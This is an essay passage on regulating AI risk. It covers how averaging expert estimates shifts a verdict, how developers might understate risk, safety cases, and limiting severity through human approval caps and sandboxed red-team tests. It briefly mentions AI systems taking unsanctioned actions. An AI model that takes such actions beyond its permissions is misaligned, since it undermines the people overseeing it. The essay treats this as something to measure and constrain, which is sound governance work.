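When a regulator compares one option with a fixed limit, the way she averages expert estimates can decide the result. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per year. One expert team estimates the risk at 1 in a million, another estimates it at 1 in 1,000, and she finds them equally credible. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, so the model fails. If she averages the exponents instead, as people often do with numbers of very different sizes, she gets about 1 in 32,000, and the model passes. Expected harm requires the ordinary average, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that the higher estimate is right. But a company that preferred the second method could present the choice as a technical detail.

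Companies would also have a reason to understate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into steps and giving each to a different assessor, so that no assessor can tell which answer would get the model approved. This should help, though it wouldn't remove a bias that all the assessors share. If five assessors each give half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate will be 1/32 of the true value.

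Sceptics also object that the most dangerous path may be missing from the list. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about safety cases, the structured arguments that some developers now write to justify a release. A safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and one that looks thorough may create false confidence. An estimate also can't be more trustworthy than the argument behind it, which matters a great deal when the claimed probability is one in a billion.

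In all five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power, finance and submarines, companies have to estimate probabilities and also show that certain events cannot happen under specified conditions. The FAA's rule against single failures is an example of the second requirement. Nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee about the inner workings of a large language model, so an AI regulator who relies on probabilities has only the weaker of the two usual kinds of evidence. But the regulator can demand firm limits on the systems around the model, such as a rule in a bank's software that no AI system can transfer more than $1,000 without a person's approval.

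### When low probability isn't enough

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier and colleagues argue that robots that keep learning will sometimes act against human values whatever their designers do, so people need to decide which of these incidents they can accept. They hold that "a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable", but that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and easy to repair.

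Taken literally, the first claim would rule out almost every option, as treating ruin as infinitely bad does. Van Lier and colleagues probably mean only that low probability is not enough on its own. They call likelihood and severity central and ask experts to assess both for every foreseeable incident. They also add three conditions: the harm the robot can do must be credibly limited, the people responsible must be able to publicly justify the remaining risk, including who bears it, and everyone must be able to revise the judgment as they learn more.

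Their example is a playground. Designers can't stop children from falling, so they limit the height of the climbing frame and put something soft underneath. They don't need to know exactly how often children fall, because they have made the worst fall survivable. Reducing severity is therefore a good approach when likelihood is uncertain. A robot in a museum might have weak motors and a switch that cuts its power, and engineers can test both in an afternoon. Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in organisations such as museums, with several people watching, before allowing them into private homes.

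The playground is a less helpful guide to general-purpose models, and van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to later work. Nobody can take back a recipe for a weapon once a model has given it out. Limiting the harm each copy of a model can do may also not limit the total harm. If a million copies can each spend $1,000 and all make the same mistake on the same day, they can lose $1 billion. The limit has to cover all the copies together, for instance by capping their total spending per hour.

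Someone who multiplies severity by likelihood could accept nearly all of this advice. Limiting the worst outcome lowers expected harm, including the part that is hardest to estimate. The disagreement returns when engineers can't limit the severity and the benefits are large. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year, and careful assessors put its yearly chance of killing a million people at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, a hundredth of the lives saved, so someone using the test would accept the model. Van Lier and colleagues would reject it, because nobody has put a credible limit on the harm.

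### What would change each side's mind

Much of the dispute over rough numbers can be tested. Before each release, developers could publish forecasts for behaviour common enough to count, such as unsanctioned actions per million tasks, and outsiders could compare them with the observed rates. If around nine in ten forecasts were within a factor of ten over several generations of models, sceptics would have good reason to trust forecasts of that kind. If the observed rates were repeatedly 100 times higher than forecast, supporters of the method should stop using it to approve releases.

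This would take more openness than there is now. Developers publish only limited information about how people use their models, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the public databases of AI incidents as voluntary and incompatible with one another. Developers also often use their most advanced models internally before anyone outside sees them, so a comparison that began at public release would miss the first months of use.

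A regulator could also give the same evidence to several teams and compare their estimates. If every estimate were well below the limit, their imprecision wouldn't matter much. But the teams could agree because they all overlooked the same risks, so the regulator should also count how many serious incidents followed a path someone had listed beforehand. If most didn't, better estimates for the listed paths would be of little use.

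Accurate estimates for common events wouldn't prove that estimates for the rarest ones are right. The straight line that Jones and colleagues extend from 900 questions to 90,000 might bend before it reaches 90 billion. People who use estimates for a catastrophe that would happen at most once will always depend partly on judgment.

Someone who shares van Lier and colleagues' view would instead need evidence about how much damage the system could do. Outside testers could use the model's full set of permissions to try to cause as much harm as possible in a sealed copy of its environment. If good testers repeatedly failed to cause irreparable harm, her condition that the harm be limited would be much closer to being met. Neither kind of test will persuade someone who takes the literal view that no probability of catastrophe is low enough. She might reconsider if she learned that going without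 the system also carried a chance of catastrophe, for example because the system would detect a new pandemic weeks before human doctors could.
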